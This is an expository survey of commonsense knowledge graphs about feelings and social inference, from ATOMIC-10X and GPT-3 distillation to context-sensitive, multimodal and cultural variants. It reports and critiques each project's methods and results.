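For plans, causes and consequences, GPT-3 wrote two to five times as many different tails as the human workers had. Its tails were less varied than theirs only for feelings and character traits, and the drop was by far the largest for feelings. GPT-3's tails for feelings were also shorter, averaging 1.8 words compared with 4.0 for the workers' tails.

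The prompt probably explains a good part of this. It included ten examples of how people feel in a situation, nine of which gave the feeling as a single word, such as "guilty" or "refreshed". The tenth was "scared about their health". A model that continues this pattern will mostly produce single words, and English has a limited number of those for feelings. The experiment therefore cannot show that GPT-3 was incapable of subtler answers. Some of the variety in the workers' answers is also trivial, because a misspelling or an extra "very" counts as a new tail.

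Still, the longer phrases can include detail that single words leave out. "Scared about their health" includes what the fear is about, while "scared" could follow a diagnosis, a burglary or a horror film. A student model trained on ATOMIC-10X gets a million examples of feelings, but almost none have this kind of detail. Acceptance rates do not measure the loss, because workers judge only whether a feeling is likely, and a broad word is likely in more situations than a precise one.

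### Greater diversity, by some measures

West and colleagues conclude that their graph surpasses the human-written one in quantity, quality and diversity. They support the claim about diversity with several measurements, which mostly describe all seven relations together:

- **Words.** They count 5.2 million "unique words" in ATOMIC-10X and 1.5 million in the human-written triples. No vocabulary is that large. For most relations the published number is about equal to the number of distinct tails times their average length, so it seems to include repeated words. For feelings alone, the same count is 5,000 for GPT-3 and 48,000 for people.
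- **Overlap.** They deleted tails that resembled another tail too closely, using BLEU as the measure. This left 4.38 million triples in ATOMIC-10X and 560,000 in the human-written graph. But they compared tails only within the same event and relation. If GPT-3 attaches "happy" to 10,000 different events, all 10,000 triples survive.
- **Predictability.** A language model trained on each graph found GPT-3's text harder to predict, with an entropy of 7.80 compared with 1.27. A varied set of events and obstacles could produce this result even if the feelings were monotonous.

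The claim holds for the graph as a whole by the number of different tails, but not by the number of different three-word sequences in the tails. In *NovaCOMET*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) counted 695,877 such sequences in ATOMIC-10X and 847,913 in ATOMIC 2020, although ATOMIC-10X had five times as many triples. ATOMIC 2020 had an advantage in this count because it included all 23 relations, among them those about physical objects. For feelings, the human-written graph is clearly more diverse.

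ATOMIC-10X also has no triples for oReact, oWant or oEffect. West and colleagues chose seven relations that they describe as causal common sense, but making someone else angry is as much an effect as becoming angry oneself. For "X and Y engage in an argument", the graph includes X's wish to avoid Y but has no relation for what Y wants. The omission also affects the comparison with human-written knowledge, because it excludes questions about other people's feelings, on which earlier models had done much worse than on questions about PersonX's. Researchers later used the triples to generate SODA, a large collection of dialogues, where the other person's responses are needed.

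### ATOMIC-10X as training for multiple-choice questions

In *CAR*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared how useful the two graphs are for training models, which workers' acceptance of triples does not measure. They turned each triple into a multiple-choice question. The head and relation became the question, the tail became the correct answer, and tails from two other triples with the same relation became the wrong answers. They trained two language models on these questions and then tested them, without further training, on five sets of commonsense questions, including Social IQa, which asks about social situations.

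| Training data | RoBERTa, average (%) | RoBERTa, Social IQa (%) | DeBERTa, average (%) | DeBERTa, Social IQa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | 65.9 | 63.1 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| ATOMIC-10X | 63.8 | 58.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| ATOMIC plus a sample of ATOMIC-10X | 67.0 | 62.9 | 72.4 | 63.4 |

ATOMIC-10X alone did not beat the much smaller ATOMIC on average with either model. The difference was small for DeBERTa, which did better with ATOMIC-10X on two of the five tests. On Social IQa, ATOMIC-10X was behind by 4.6 points with RoBERTa and 2.4 with DeBERTa, but that test takes its situations from ATOMIC, which gave ATOMIC an advantage. The last row shows the best average from adding GPT-3's triples to ATOMIC, a gain of about one point or less.

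Wang and colleagues tried five cutoffs for the critic's score and found that stricter filtering did not help, with RoBERTa's average staying between 63.1% and 63.8%. In the original experiment, the same kind of filter had raised the student's acceptance rate by nine points. Removing false statements apparently does little to help a model choose between a good answer and a worse one, even though it makes the model's own statements more acceptable.

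*CAR* offers an explanation that fits the results for feelings. Many of GPT-3's tails are "general and vague", so a tail from one event is often true of another. If the correct answer is "proud" and a supposedly wrong one is "happy", the model learns to reject a good answer. This is plausible, but the study's check gives it little support. Three expert annotators looked at samples of 300 questions and found a wrong answer that was plausible in 42.7% of those with added GPT-3 triples, compared with 45.7% for ATOMIC alone. They also judged 95.7% of GPT-3's added triples plausible, compared with 88.0% of ATOMIC's, so accuracy was not the problem either.

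It helped more to make events more general, for example by replacing "bar" with "entertainment place", and to use these general categories to avoid answers marked wrong that might be right. With these changes, ATOMIC's averages rose to 67.6% and 73.9%.

### Open questions in NovaCOMET

ATOMIC-10X was limited partly by its fixed list of relations, which *NovaCOMET* replaced with open questions. Each entry in its graph, NovAtomic, has a context, a question and an answer, all in ordinary language. A version of GPT-3 wrote about 102,000 contexts for $40, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, wrote questions and answers about them for $337. The graph has 2.18 million entries and cost about a fifteenth as much as ATOMIC-10X.

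Some of the most frequent questions were what time it is, what the weather is like, who PersonX is and how PersonX and PersonY know each other. ATOMIC had no category for this kind of information, and most of it matters for predicting a reaction. NovAtomic's answers were also far less repetitive than ATOMIC-10X's tails, with 93.2% distinct compared with 13.5%. These figures cover every kind of question, so they do not show how much more varied the answers about feelings became.

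Workers judged the plausibility of 20,000 entries, most of them from NovAtomic, and the researchers trained a critic on their judgments. The student was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. During training, the researchers hid random parts of the entries so that the model learned to fill in a missing context or question as well as an answer. On 100 questions from ATOMIC 2020, its answers scored 0.85 out of 1 in human ratings, compared with 0.76 for Flan-T5, a model of the same size trained to follow instructions in general. Filtering the training data with the critic raised the score by only 0.001, apparently because the teacher was by 2023 making too few mistakes for filtering to matter much on this test.

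### More detail about the mind, and fewer words for feelings

Other projects used language models to write more elaborate entries. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 400 ATOMIC events as fuller situations for *COKE*, then add thoughts, actions, emotions and the clues that prompt the thoughts. For example, someone who misses several calls may worry that something is wrong at work if the calls came from an employer, but may feel loved if they came from a girlfriend.

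Eight graduate students in social psychology, rather than a critic, selected and corrected the output. They kept about 70% of it, which left 45,369 chains from situation to emotion. The emotion is always one of six (love, surprise, joy, sadness, anger or fear), an even smaller set than GPT-3's 2,000 tails. But each emotion comes with a thought that explains it, and "fearful" after "I may mess up the speech" is more informative than a precise adjective without a reason.

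In *Acquiring Common Chinese Emotional Events Using Large Language Model*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 726 Chinese expressions that signal an emotional event, such as the words for "lose" and "obtain", and had a language model complete them. A classifier removed the bad completions, leaving 102,218 events, and human reviewers judged 96% of a sample correct. Each event's emotion is labeled only as positive or negative, so being criticized and losing a phone get the same label.

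Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *PCoKG*, brought back all nine ATOMIC relations and added personality. They built the graph in three steps:

1. Three language models scored events from ATOMIC 2020 for how differently people with different personalities would respond. The researchers kept an event and relation only if all three gave a high score.
2. Another model wrote inferences while playing one of the 16 types in the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people by preferences such as introversion or extraversion.
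3. Two models argued over whether the inference suited the type, and a third judged the debate and could send the inference back for revision.

The graph has 521,316 entries. Three psychology students rated a sample at 1.63 out of 2 for matching the personality and 1.78 for coherence. Their ratings confirmed that the answers match the descriptions of the Myers-Briggs types, but no people of those types answered any questions. Psychologists have also criticized the Myers-Briggs system. Some entries read like caricatures. For example, when PersonX locks PersonY's keys in PersonY's car, one type does it "just for fun" and another to measure how quickly PersonY responds.

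The relation oReact also has a different meaning in *PCoKG* than in ATOMIC, where it describes how other people feel. In *PCoKG*, the researchers selected events for oReact by asking whether different personality types would make different assumptions about how others feel. A tail therefore describes PersonX's guess about how PersonY feels, and PersonY has no personality type.

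## How later systems make inferences depend on context

If PersonY asks PersonX to come out for ice cream, PersonX may feel excited or disappointed, depending on whether PersonX is free to go. *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference* (2022) includes two dialogues about ice cream that differ in their fourth utterance. Its model infers that the speaker is excited to go to the ice cream shop in one dialogue and disappointed because he can't go in the other.

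A model that sees only the invitation has no way to tell these cases apart, however good it is. The best it can do is to average over all the contexts in which the event might happen:

P(t | h, r) = Σ P(c | h) × P(t | h, r, c), summed over the contexts c

Here h is the head, r the relation and t the tail. Suppose that people are free to go 70% of the time (an invented figure), and that they feel excited if they are free and disappointed if they aren't. The model should give "excited" a probability of 0.7. With greedy decoding it will output "excited" every time, including for the 30% who have to work. More triples or more parameters would not help, because the input is the same in both cases.

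### ParaCOMET and whole stories

*Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) introduced ParaCOMET, a version of COMET that takes a whole story as input. In one of the paper's stories, the water bill at Ella's house has been high, and later "Ella walked around the property". The output of a model given only the later sentence is that she wanted to admire the view, while ParaCOMET's is that she wanted to find a leak.

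Nobody had annotated inferences for whole stories on the necessary scale, and paying people to do it would have been expensive. The researchers instead assembled training data automatically from a collection of 98,000 five-sentence stories:

1. **Candidates.** They collected about ten possible inferences for each sentence and relation. In one version of the data, these came from ATOMIC events that shared a noun or verb phrase with the sentence. In the other, COMET generated them from the sentence alone.
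2. **Insertion.** They turned each candidate into a short sentence, such as "PersonX wanted to find a leak", and placed it in the story after the sentence it was about.
3. **Scoring.** A language model measured how predictable the resulting text was, using the average −log₂ P per token. A low value suggests that the inference fits the story. For causes, such as intentions, the researchers used the story only up to that point. For effects, such as feelings, they used all five sentences.
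4. **Filtering.** They kept the five best candidates for each sentence and relation.

Crowdworkers who checked a sample of the inferences this filter kept judged only 34% relevant to the story, though they were strict and rejected ambiguous ones. One rejected inference was that a person who sees very long lines at the grocery store feels relieved.

ParaCOMET is a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Its input is the whole story, a token for the number of the sentence in question, and a token for the relation, so the model can use what happens both before and after that sentence.

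A second version also has a memory of the inferences it has already made about the same story. It stores each inference as a vector, a list of numbers, and finds the one most similar to its representation of the story. It then adds this vector, m, to that representation, C, after a learned transformation:

C′ = C + proj(m)

If the model has already inferred that Ella wants to know why her bill is high, that inference can influence what it writes about her walk. The memory contains inferences from the automatic dataset during training, but the model's own earlier outputs during use, so a mistake about one sentence can affect its inferences about the next.

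### What raters thought of ParaCOMET

Crowdworkers read the full stories and rated 336 inferences from 1 (doesn't make sense) to 5 (obviously true), with 3 meaning plausible. The middle column of the table leaves out the inferences that were merely plausible.

| Model | Plausible or true (%) | Generally or obviously true (%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, greedy decoding | 49.4 | 31.6 | 2.57 |
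| COMET, beam search | 63.7 | 37.5 | 2.93 |
| ParaCOMET, trained on matched ATOMIC triples | 68.5 | 45.8 | 3.21 |
| The same, with memory | 66.7 | 38.7 | 3.05 |
| ParaCOMET, trained on COMET's outputs | 74.4 | 50.6 | 3.44 |
| The same, with memory | 77.4 | 45.8 | 3.42 |

All four versions of ParaCOMET did better than COMET, but the value of the memory is much less clear. The memory raised the best score by three points, which is at most ten inferences, but lowered the score of the version trained on matched triples. In both cases, raters considered a smaller share of the inferences true and a larger share merely plausible when the memory was used. Gabriel and colleagues see the plausible inferences as a strength because they tend to be less obvious. The raters may also just have been less convinced by them.

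ParaCOMET's advantage was larger on personal blog posts, which it had not trained on. The researchers assessed 111 inferences and judged 70% of ParaCOMET's true or plausible, compared with 48% of COMET's. In one post, the narrator writes, "We got the new equipment right away," after lightning has destroyed a radio station's router and modem. COMET gave the narrator's motive as "to be a good cook", while ParaCOMET gave it as "to have better internet".

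Many inferences still conflicted with the story. A classifier found a contradiction in 46% of stories for COMET and in 41% for the best version of ParaCOMET. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and makes mistakes, so the modest improvement is more informative than the exact percentages.

These comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement came from context, because ParaCOMET was trained on thousands of stories like those in the main test and COMET on short phrases. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on the same stories but given only one sentence at a time.

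### GLUCOSE's specific statements and general rules

*GLUCOSE* compares each of its models with a baseline trained without the story in the input, and every baseline did worse.

The project also changed what workers write down. In one story, a car turns in front of Gage, who turns his bike sharply and falls off. A worker explains Gage's turn twice:

- **Specific statement:** Gage wants safety, and this motivates him to turn his bike.
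- **General rule:** Someone wants safety, and this motivates them to move away from something (that is dangerous).

The phrase in brackets is a condition, and ATOMIC triples have no slot for conditions. The rule can apply to new stories without applying to every case in which someone moves away from something.

ATOMIC also mixes answers about different situations, such as arriving the next day for a vacation and arriving for a reunion. In GLUCOSE, the same worker answers all ten questions about a sentence's causes and effects with the story in view, so the answers describe one situation.

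The collection has about 670,000 annotations, half of them specific and half general, for 4,881 children's stories. When asked what emotion an event caused, GPT-2 scored 0.6 out of 3 in human ratings before training on the collection, and one version scored 2.4 after training. A T5 model did better and came close to the workers' answers on many of the ten questions. Models were generally better at specific statements than at general rules, because a rule must also hold outside the story.

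However, the researchers kept only test questions to which three workers had given nearly the same answer. This makes scoring reliable but excludes situations in which sensible readers disagree about what someone feels.

### Facts that strengthen or weaken an inference

In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) kept ATOMIC's short events and added one fact at a time, whereas a full story changes many things at once. They studied defeasible inference, in which new information can weaken or overturn a conclusion. For example, people sitting around a rectangular table may be having a work meeting, but this becomes much less likely if they are toddlers, as *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) points out.

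Their definition has three parts: a premise, a hypothesis and an update. An update is a weakener if a person would find the hypothesis less likely after learning it, and a strengthener if more likely. In ATOMIC, the premise is the event and the hypothesis is the tail. If PersonX adopts a cat, PersonX may feel loved, but this is less likely if PersonX needs a barn cat to deal with mice. PersonX may have a pool party to hang out with friends, which is more likely if the party is for a birthday and less likely if it is a family reunion.

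Crowdworkers wrote roughly 43,000 such updates for ATOMIC. The updates cover only the six relations about PersonX, so the data contain no facts that would change how PersonY feels about a compliment.

They then trained RoBERTa to tell strengtheners from weakeners, and tried removing parts of its input:

| Information available | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Event, inference and update | 78.3 |
| Inference and update | 77.7 |
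| Update alone | 65.2 |
| People, with everything | 78.2 |
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.5 |

RoBERTa matched human performance, but it did almost as well without the event. This is partly legitimate, since "wanted to hang out with friends" and "was having a family reunion" conflict whatever the event is. The 65% accuracy from the update alone is more worrying, because it means that weakeners and strengtheners differ in wording or subject matter, and that a model can exploit this without using the inference the update is supposed to change.

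Writing a suitable update was harder. Raters judged that 62% of the updates from the largest GPT-2 had the intended effect, compared with 78% of those written by people. When the event was left out of GPT-2's input, the figure was still 60%.

People who drop an inference can usually explain why. Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, trained a model to give such explanations for the same task and found that most were trivial. Models of that period could often detect that a fact mattered, but this is weak evidence that they represented why it mattered.

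### Inferences within a conversation

In a conversation, the information that explains a remark may be several turns away. For *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022), annotators read whole dialogues between two people and made inferences about selected utterances. They wrote about 53,000 inferences of five types: what caused the utterance, what follows from it, what had to be true beforehand, what motivated the speaker, and how the listener reacts emotionally.

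In one dialogue, Jenny explains that she is moving from a small village to London, and her friend hopes for an invitation to stay. Jenny replies, "Of course I will." In the annotation, the listener is happy for her and looks forward to the invitation. This inference depends on the earlier lines, because Jenny's reply alone doesn't show what she has agreed to do.

*CICERO* also makes clear whose feeling is being described, because the listener in a two-person dialogue is always a particular person, unlike the vague "others" of ATOMIC's oReact. Reactions make up only about 8.5% of the inferences, though, because annotators described them only for the last utterance of a dialogue.

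Even with context, about 80% of the inferences are speculative, meaning they are consistent with the dialogue but not contained in it. Annotators also checked machine-written alternatives to the original answers and found at least one acceptable alternative for 14% of the questions.

### Choosing which stored facts apply

A system can also keep a context-free graph and look up only the facts that suit the situation. *ComFact* (2022) treats this selection as a separate task and provides more than 293,000 facts linked to particular contexts. Its main finding is that the usual rules of thumb for selecting facts perform poorly.

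It is hard to choose inferences that fit the context. In ParaCOMET's training data, for example, a story sentence may share a noun or verb phrase with an ATOMIC event whose inferences make no sense in the story. Dialogue systems that add predicted feelings to their input have to make this choice for every message.

Selection can only return facts already in the graph, a limit ParaCOMET does not share. If no worker wrote that someone might walk around a property to find a leak, a perfect selector could at best reject the exercise and the view as reasons.

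### Abstraction, the opposite approach

All of these projects make inferences more specific. *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2022) instead makes them more general by replacing the details of ATOMIC's events with concepts, so that one inference can cover many events. The resulting graph is known as AbstractATOMIC.

*CAT* (2023), which builds on this graph, describes the procedure. A program identifies the parts of an event that could be more general and looks for matching concepts in the existing resources Probase and WordNet. "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee" might become "PersonX drinks a beverage". The program then connects the abstract event to the relations and tails of the original one. A program can later apply the result to tea, which ATOMIC's workers may never have considered.

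Only the head becomes abstract, so the original inference may no longer fit. When "coffee" becomes "beverage", "feels refreshed" still fits fairly well, but "stays awake" does not because it depends on the caffeine. Each abstract triple therefore needs checking, even if the original was correct.

He and colleagues found that adding abstract knowledge helped models with commonsense inference and with questions they had not trained on. In the later *CAR* experiments, abstraction also helped more than adding millions of triples from GPT-3. But abstraction improves coverage without making inferences more sensitive to circumstances. Knowledge of how people usually feel about beverages doesn't include the fact that this PersonX has been told to give up caffeine. GLUCOSE's general rules are a compromise, since they replace Gage with "someone" but keep the condition that the thing he avoids is dangerous.

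### Images

A picture can supply context that a short description leaves out. *VisualCOMET* (2020) gives the example of a desperate man in the water, holding onto a statue. The caption "a man in a black shirt swimming in water" would be accurate, but anyone who saw the picture would suspect an accident, perhaps a sinking ship. The task is to infer from an image what happened before, what may happen next and what the people intend.

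None of these is visible in a still image, so the answers are an onlooker's guesses, just as ATOMIC's are a reader's. The onlooker has more evidence, because a face shows desperation that the word "swimming" does not convey. But none of the three types of inference is specifically about feelings.

*MMCOMET* adds about 3.9 million images to the heads and tails of 989,000 triples from ATOMIC 2020. It takes images for concrete phrases from collections of captioned images and searches the web for images of abstract phrases, which make up about 72% of all the phrases.

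Emotional reactions were the hardest to illustrate. Phrases for reactions averaged 2.95 on a scale of word concreteness, the lowest of all 19 relations, compared with 4.15 for locations. Annotators looked at seven images per phrase and counted how many matched it at least partly. At least five images matched for 77.5% of the reaction phrases, the lowest share of any relation, and for all of the location phrases.

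The images add no new context to the inferences. Each phrase gets its own pictures, so a triple in which someone feels grateful after a favour may come with pictures of a favour and of an unrelated grateful person. The claim that the favour leads to gratitude still comes from crowdworkers who read a phrase.

The images did help somewhat with finding relevant knowledge. In a test of reasoning about scenes, three models had to choose the best rationale for a question about an image:

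| Model | No added knowledge (%) | Text triples (%) | MMCOMET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.3 | 62.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3 38B | 73.8 | 74.1 | 75.3 |

Text triples made two of the three models worse, and MMCOMET's gains were at most 1.5 points. On a broader benchmark, adding all of MMCOMET's knowledge to every question lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 71.6% to 70.0%. When a separate program decided which knowledge to add, if any, accuracy rose to 72.6%. This supports *ComFact*'s emphasis on selection and suggests that recent models gain little from a graph of typical inferences unless something filters it.

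### Tracing emotions through a scene

Video can show how a feeling develops and how other people respond to it. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE-Bench, a benchmark of 3,746 questions based on 646 videos. The questions cover what caused an emotion, what the person felt and showed, and what effect this had.

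In one clip, a customer in a shoe store makes it clear that he is going to steal a pair of shoes, since store policy is not to chase thieves. The employee politely offers to get him a different size. According to the annotation, the employee feels surprised and anxious but acts cheerful to stay professional. This makes the customer more confident, and he leaves with the shoes.

ATOMIC has a relation for how PersonX feels but none for the emotion PersonX shows. TRACE-Bench labels felt and shown emotion separately and records whether the person suppresses a feeling, exaggerates it, replaces it with another or fakes one. Knowledge of typical reactions helps here because a viewer who knows that a threat of theft usually makes employees anxious has a reason to doubt a threatened employee's friendly manner.

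Two people and several models answered the same 50 questions for each task. GPT-5, no longer a new model by then, did best of the ordinary models compared. TRACER, the researchers' own method, uses existing models to list what is observable, work out what it means for each character, and cite this evidence for every conclusion.

| Task | People | GPT-5 | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person feels and shows | 83.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
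| How the person controls what they show | 72.3 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| What caused the emotion | 85.6 | 75.8 | 84.4 |
| What effect it had | 78.9 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| The whole sequence | 75.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Average | 79.2 | 58.8 | 63.6 |

Both models came closest to people on causes and scored lowest on how a person controls their display of emotion. Li and colleagues examined this weakness in 58 moments when a character's display differed from the annotated feeling. GPT-5's descriptions gave the correct feeling in 50% of these moments and gave the displayed emotion as the real one in 19%. When the researchers supplied notes on what was at stake for each character, the first figure rose to 60% and the second fell to 7%.

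The models also made the opposite mistake. When the question asked whether someone was controlling their display and the correct answer was no, GPT-5, TRACER and one of the Qwen models wrongly answered yes in 76–96% of cases. They apparently had trouble judging when a typical reaction should override the observed evidence, and the wording of the task shifted their answers in either direction.

The benchmark's labels are still guesses by onlookers. A model drafted them from the video and subtitles, and human annotators then corrected the drafts, rejected bad ones and added missing episodes. Two of the three video sources are collections of movie clips, so many of the people in the scenes are fictional characters, and nobody could ask them how they felt. The human score of 79 therefore measures how well two viewers agreed with the annotators about the mental states of the people in the scenes.

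## Whose common sense the graphs record

A triple means that the people the researchers asked thought its tail was likely. Crowdworkers both wrote and checked ATOMIC's answers, in English. If the writers and checkers share a custom, an answer based on it passes the check, and nothing in the triple marks the custom as local.

People who do this kind of work don't represent humanity as a whole, or even one country. For *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense* (2024), Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks. Nguyen and colleagues later reused their answers to evaluate language models. Nearly all the participants were from the United States, and their average age was 44. About 80% were white, 62% had at least a four-year degree, and there were about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. ATOMIC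 used different workers, so these figures only suggest what such a group may look like. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), by Tonga, Liu and colleagues, describes ATOMIC and the work that followed it as "largely Western-centric", though this is a judgement and not the result of a count.

### Weddings and funerals in two countries

Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, put ATOMIC's kind of questions to people in the United States and India. They chose six rituals that exist in both countries and that a word or two can name: births, coming of age, weddings, funerals, new year and birthdays. The survey had three parts:

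1. Participants gave their place of birth, languages and religion, and those of the people who raised them.
2. They described a typical ritual of one kind in their society, including where it happens, how long it lasts, how many people come and who the most important people are.
3. For each important person, they answered questions adapted from ATOMIC. These covered what the person intends and needs beforehand, what the person uses during the event, and what the person does and feels afterwards.

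The researchers collected 39 responses from Americans and 38 from Indians, with at least five for each ritual in each country. The answers differed most for weddings and funerals:

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a wedding | a few hours | several days |
| Wedding guests | under 100 | several hundred |
| What occupies the bride | planning, such as the dress | customs, and getting to know the groom's family |
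| Most important person after the couple | the bride's mother | the groom's mother |
| Length of a funeral | a few hours | 13 days |

Some Indian participants added that the bride might still have to get to know the groom himself. ATOMIC's xNeed tails for "PersonX gets married" would therefore differ between the two countries. A combined graph would list the dress and the unfamiliar groom together, although the two are not usually part of the same wedding.

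The survey included questions about feelings, but the published findings concern customs and roles. They are only indirect evidence that emotional reactions differ, because people often react to whether others meet expectations set by custom. For example, if a guest leaves after four hours, a host who expected an afternoon visit will presumably not mind, but one who expected a three-day stay may be hurt.

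About six answers per ritual from each country are also far too few to describe either country. Acharya and colleagues treat their results as qualitative. They used nationality as a stand-in for culture, although the Indian participants had several native languages. The differences in the table are large enough to show that a single answer would be wrong for many people, but they don't show how customs vary within India or the United States.

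### Chains of inference for five countries

Surveys like this are slow to scale up. Tonga and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4o, write a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. It covers 65 subjects, such as breakfast, greetings, wedding gifts and inheritance. They built an English version for each country and a local-language version for all but England.

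The graph has five relations. Three (xNeed, xEffect and oEffect) come from ATOMIC. The other two, xNext and oNext, describe what PersonX or others will probably want to do next. Feelings have no relation of their own, so they appear among the effects, as when others "feel angry" after an insult.

The model wrote chains of events by a repeated procedure:

1. **First statements.** The prompt gave a country, a language and a subject, and asked for if-then statements that link two actions.
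2. **Filling in.** For each statement about what someone would do next, the model wrote the smaller steps between the first action and the second.
3. **Continuing.** The model then wrote what would follow the second action, with the original statement as context.
4. **Merging.** A program compared each new action with those already in the graph. If the similarity score was above 0.8, it used the existing wording, which allowed separate chains to join.
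5. **Repeating.** The researchers ran the expansion three times, keeping at most six statements from each list for the next round.

ATOMIC's entries rarely lead to one another, but in these graphs a single subject can lead to a long sequence of actions. Removing duplicates and malformed entries left 37,363 statements in the English graphs and 16,709 in the local-language graphs.

Two people from each country rated samples. They were native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were also from there. They judged whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether each chain was coherent. The table gives the percentage of positive judgements.

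| Country | Language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China | English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China | Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt | English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan | English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan | Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia | English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
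| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

A statement can score low for specificity and still be true. Nearly all of the statements about England were correct, but most would also have been true elsewhere.

English scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were coherence for Japan, and coherence and specificity for Indonesia. Tonga and colleagues had expected the local languages to score higher, and they suggest that GPT-4o learned from too little text in those languages.

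Reporting bias may also contribute, though the study did not test this. Someone who writes about a Chinese wedding in English often has to explain the customs, while someone who writes in Chinese can assume that readers know them. A model's English training data would then contain more explicit statements about Chinese customs than its Chinese training data. Another untested possibility is that the very low figure for Arabic is partly due to the researchers' use of Modern Standard Arabic. Many countries share it, so the model may have written about Arab customs in general instead of Egyptian ones.

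Length alone doesn't seem to explain the poor coherence of the English chains about Japan. Longer chains have more places to go wrong, and these had an average length of 18.2, compared with 4.1 for the Japanese ones. But the English chains about Egypt were almost as long, at 17.4, and had the best coherence of all.

### Where the local language helped more

The ratings measure the quality of the statements by themselves. Tonga and colleagues also gave some of them to smaller language models as background for multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab customs. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy changed as follows:

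| Added knowledge | Indonesian customs (points) | Arab customs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English statements | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| English chains | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Local-language statements | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Local-language chains | +1.2 | −1.2 |

Local-language knowledge did better than English knowledge in every comparison, even though raters had mostly preferred the English graphs. The benefits were small, and only one of the four kinds of knowledge helped with Arab customs.

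The averages for Arab customs also combine very different results. Half of the models scored between 33% and 35% without help, about the same as guessing among three options. Among the rest, Arabic statements raised the score of one version of Qwen2.5 from 49.3% to 59.6% but lowered that of a version of Gemma 2 from 57.3% to 42.9%. Adding this knowledge to a system without first testing it on that system would therefore be risky.

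The results for stories were clearer. When models wrote short stories in English about life in China, Egypt and Indonesia, a chain from the graph raised their cultural relevance ratings in all nine combinations of model and country. The rating for one model's stories about Egypt rose from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Stories in the local languages improved less consistently.

### Emotional events in Chinese

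Wang and colleagues started with the language instead of a list of customs when they built their collection of 102,218 Chinese emotional events. The expression that produced the most events is *bei*, which marks something as happening to a person, as in having one's phone confiscated or receiving praise for being responsible. The researchers combined *bei* with 918 verbs and had SparkDesk, a Chinese language model, complete the phrases. The completed phrases make up more than half of the collection.

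An English graph translated into Chinese would not be organized this way, and there was little existing Chinese material on emotional events. Wang and colleagues found that such events made up only about 1% of the nodes in the Chinese part of ConceptNet.

The checks on the collection covered its language more than people's feelings. Three students of Chinese language and literature judged whether events made sense linguistically and semantically, and accepted 94–96% of them. SparkDesk labeled each *bei* event as emotionally positive or negative, and reviewers found no mistakes in a sample of 200. Nearly all the other events got their label from the expression they contained, such as "lose" or "obtain", and one of the researchers, working alone, had classified these expressions.

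The collection therefore makes Chinese events available to programs but does not show that Chinese speakers react differently from anyone else. Losing a wallet, for example, is probably unpleasant everywhere. Two labels also cannot record much cultural difference. Public praise could be purely pleasing in one place and also embarrassing in another, yet both reactions might be labeled "positive".

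### How far people in one country agree

Even people from the same country disagree about common sense. When Whiting and Watts asked their participants whether "eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 agreed. The survey's two questions, whether a person agrees and whether most others would, together give every statement a score:

m = √(c × a), with c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

Here d is the share of people who agree with the statement, so c is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous. The term a is the share who correctly predict the majority's opinion. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, so c is 0.73, a is 0.95 and the score is 0.83.

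Nguyen and colleagues calculated the same score for language models by treating each model's probabilities as proportions of an imaginary population. In GPT-3.5's population, 95% agreed with the statement about experience but only 40% expected others to agree, which gave a score of 0.60.

The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, while scores from two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60. The real gap is probably wider, because each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, which makes its scores noisy, whereas the models were compared with the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for sample size, suggests that two full samples would correlate at about 0.75.

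The correlation also does not reflect whether people agree or disagree with a statement. If 90% of people agree with it and 90% of a model's population disagree, c is 0.8 for both. A model could therefore match the human scores while giving the opposite answers. The study's other comparison, in which 25 of the 35 models fell below the median participant, avoids this problem because it is based on how often a model agrees with the human majority.

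The statements from ATOMIC have names in place of PersonX and PersonY, as in "If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max". Nguyen and colleagues do not report separate results for these statements. The closest available comparison is between statements about social life and statements about the physical world, and 32 of the 35 models did worse on the social ones. People also agreed with each other less about social life.

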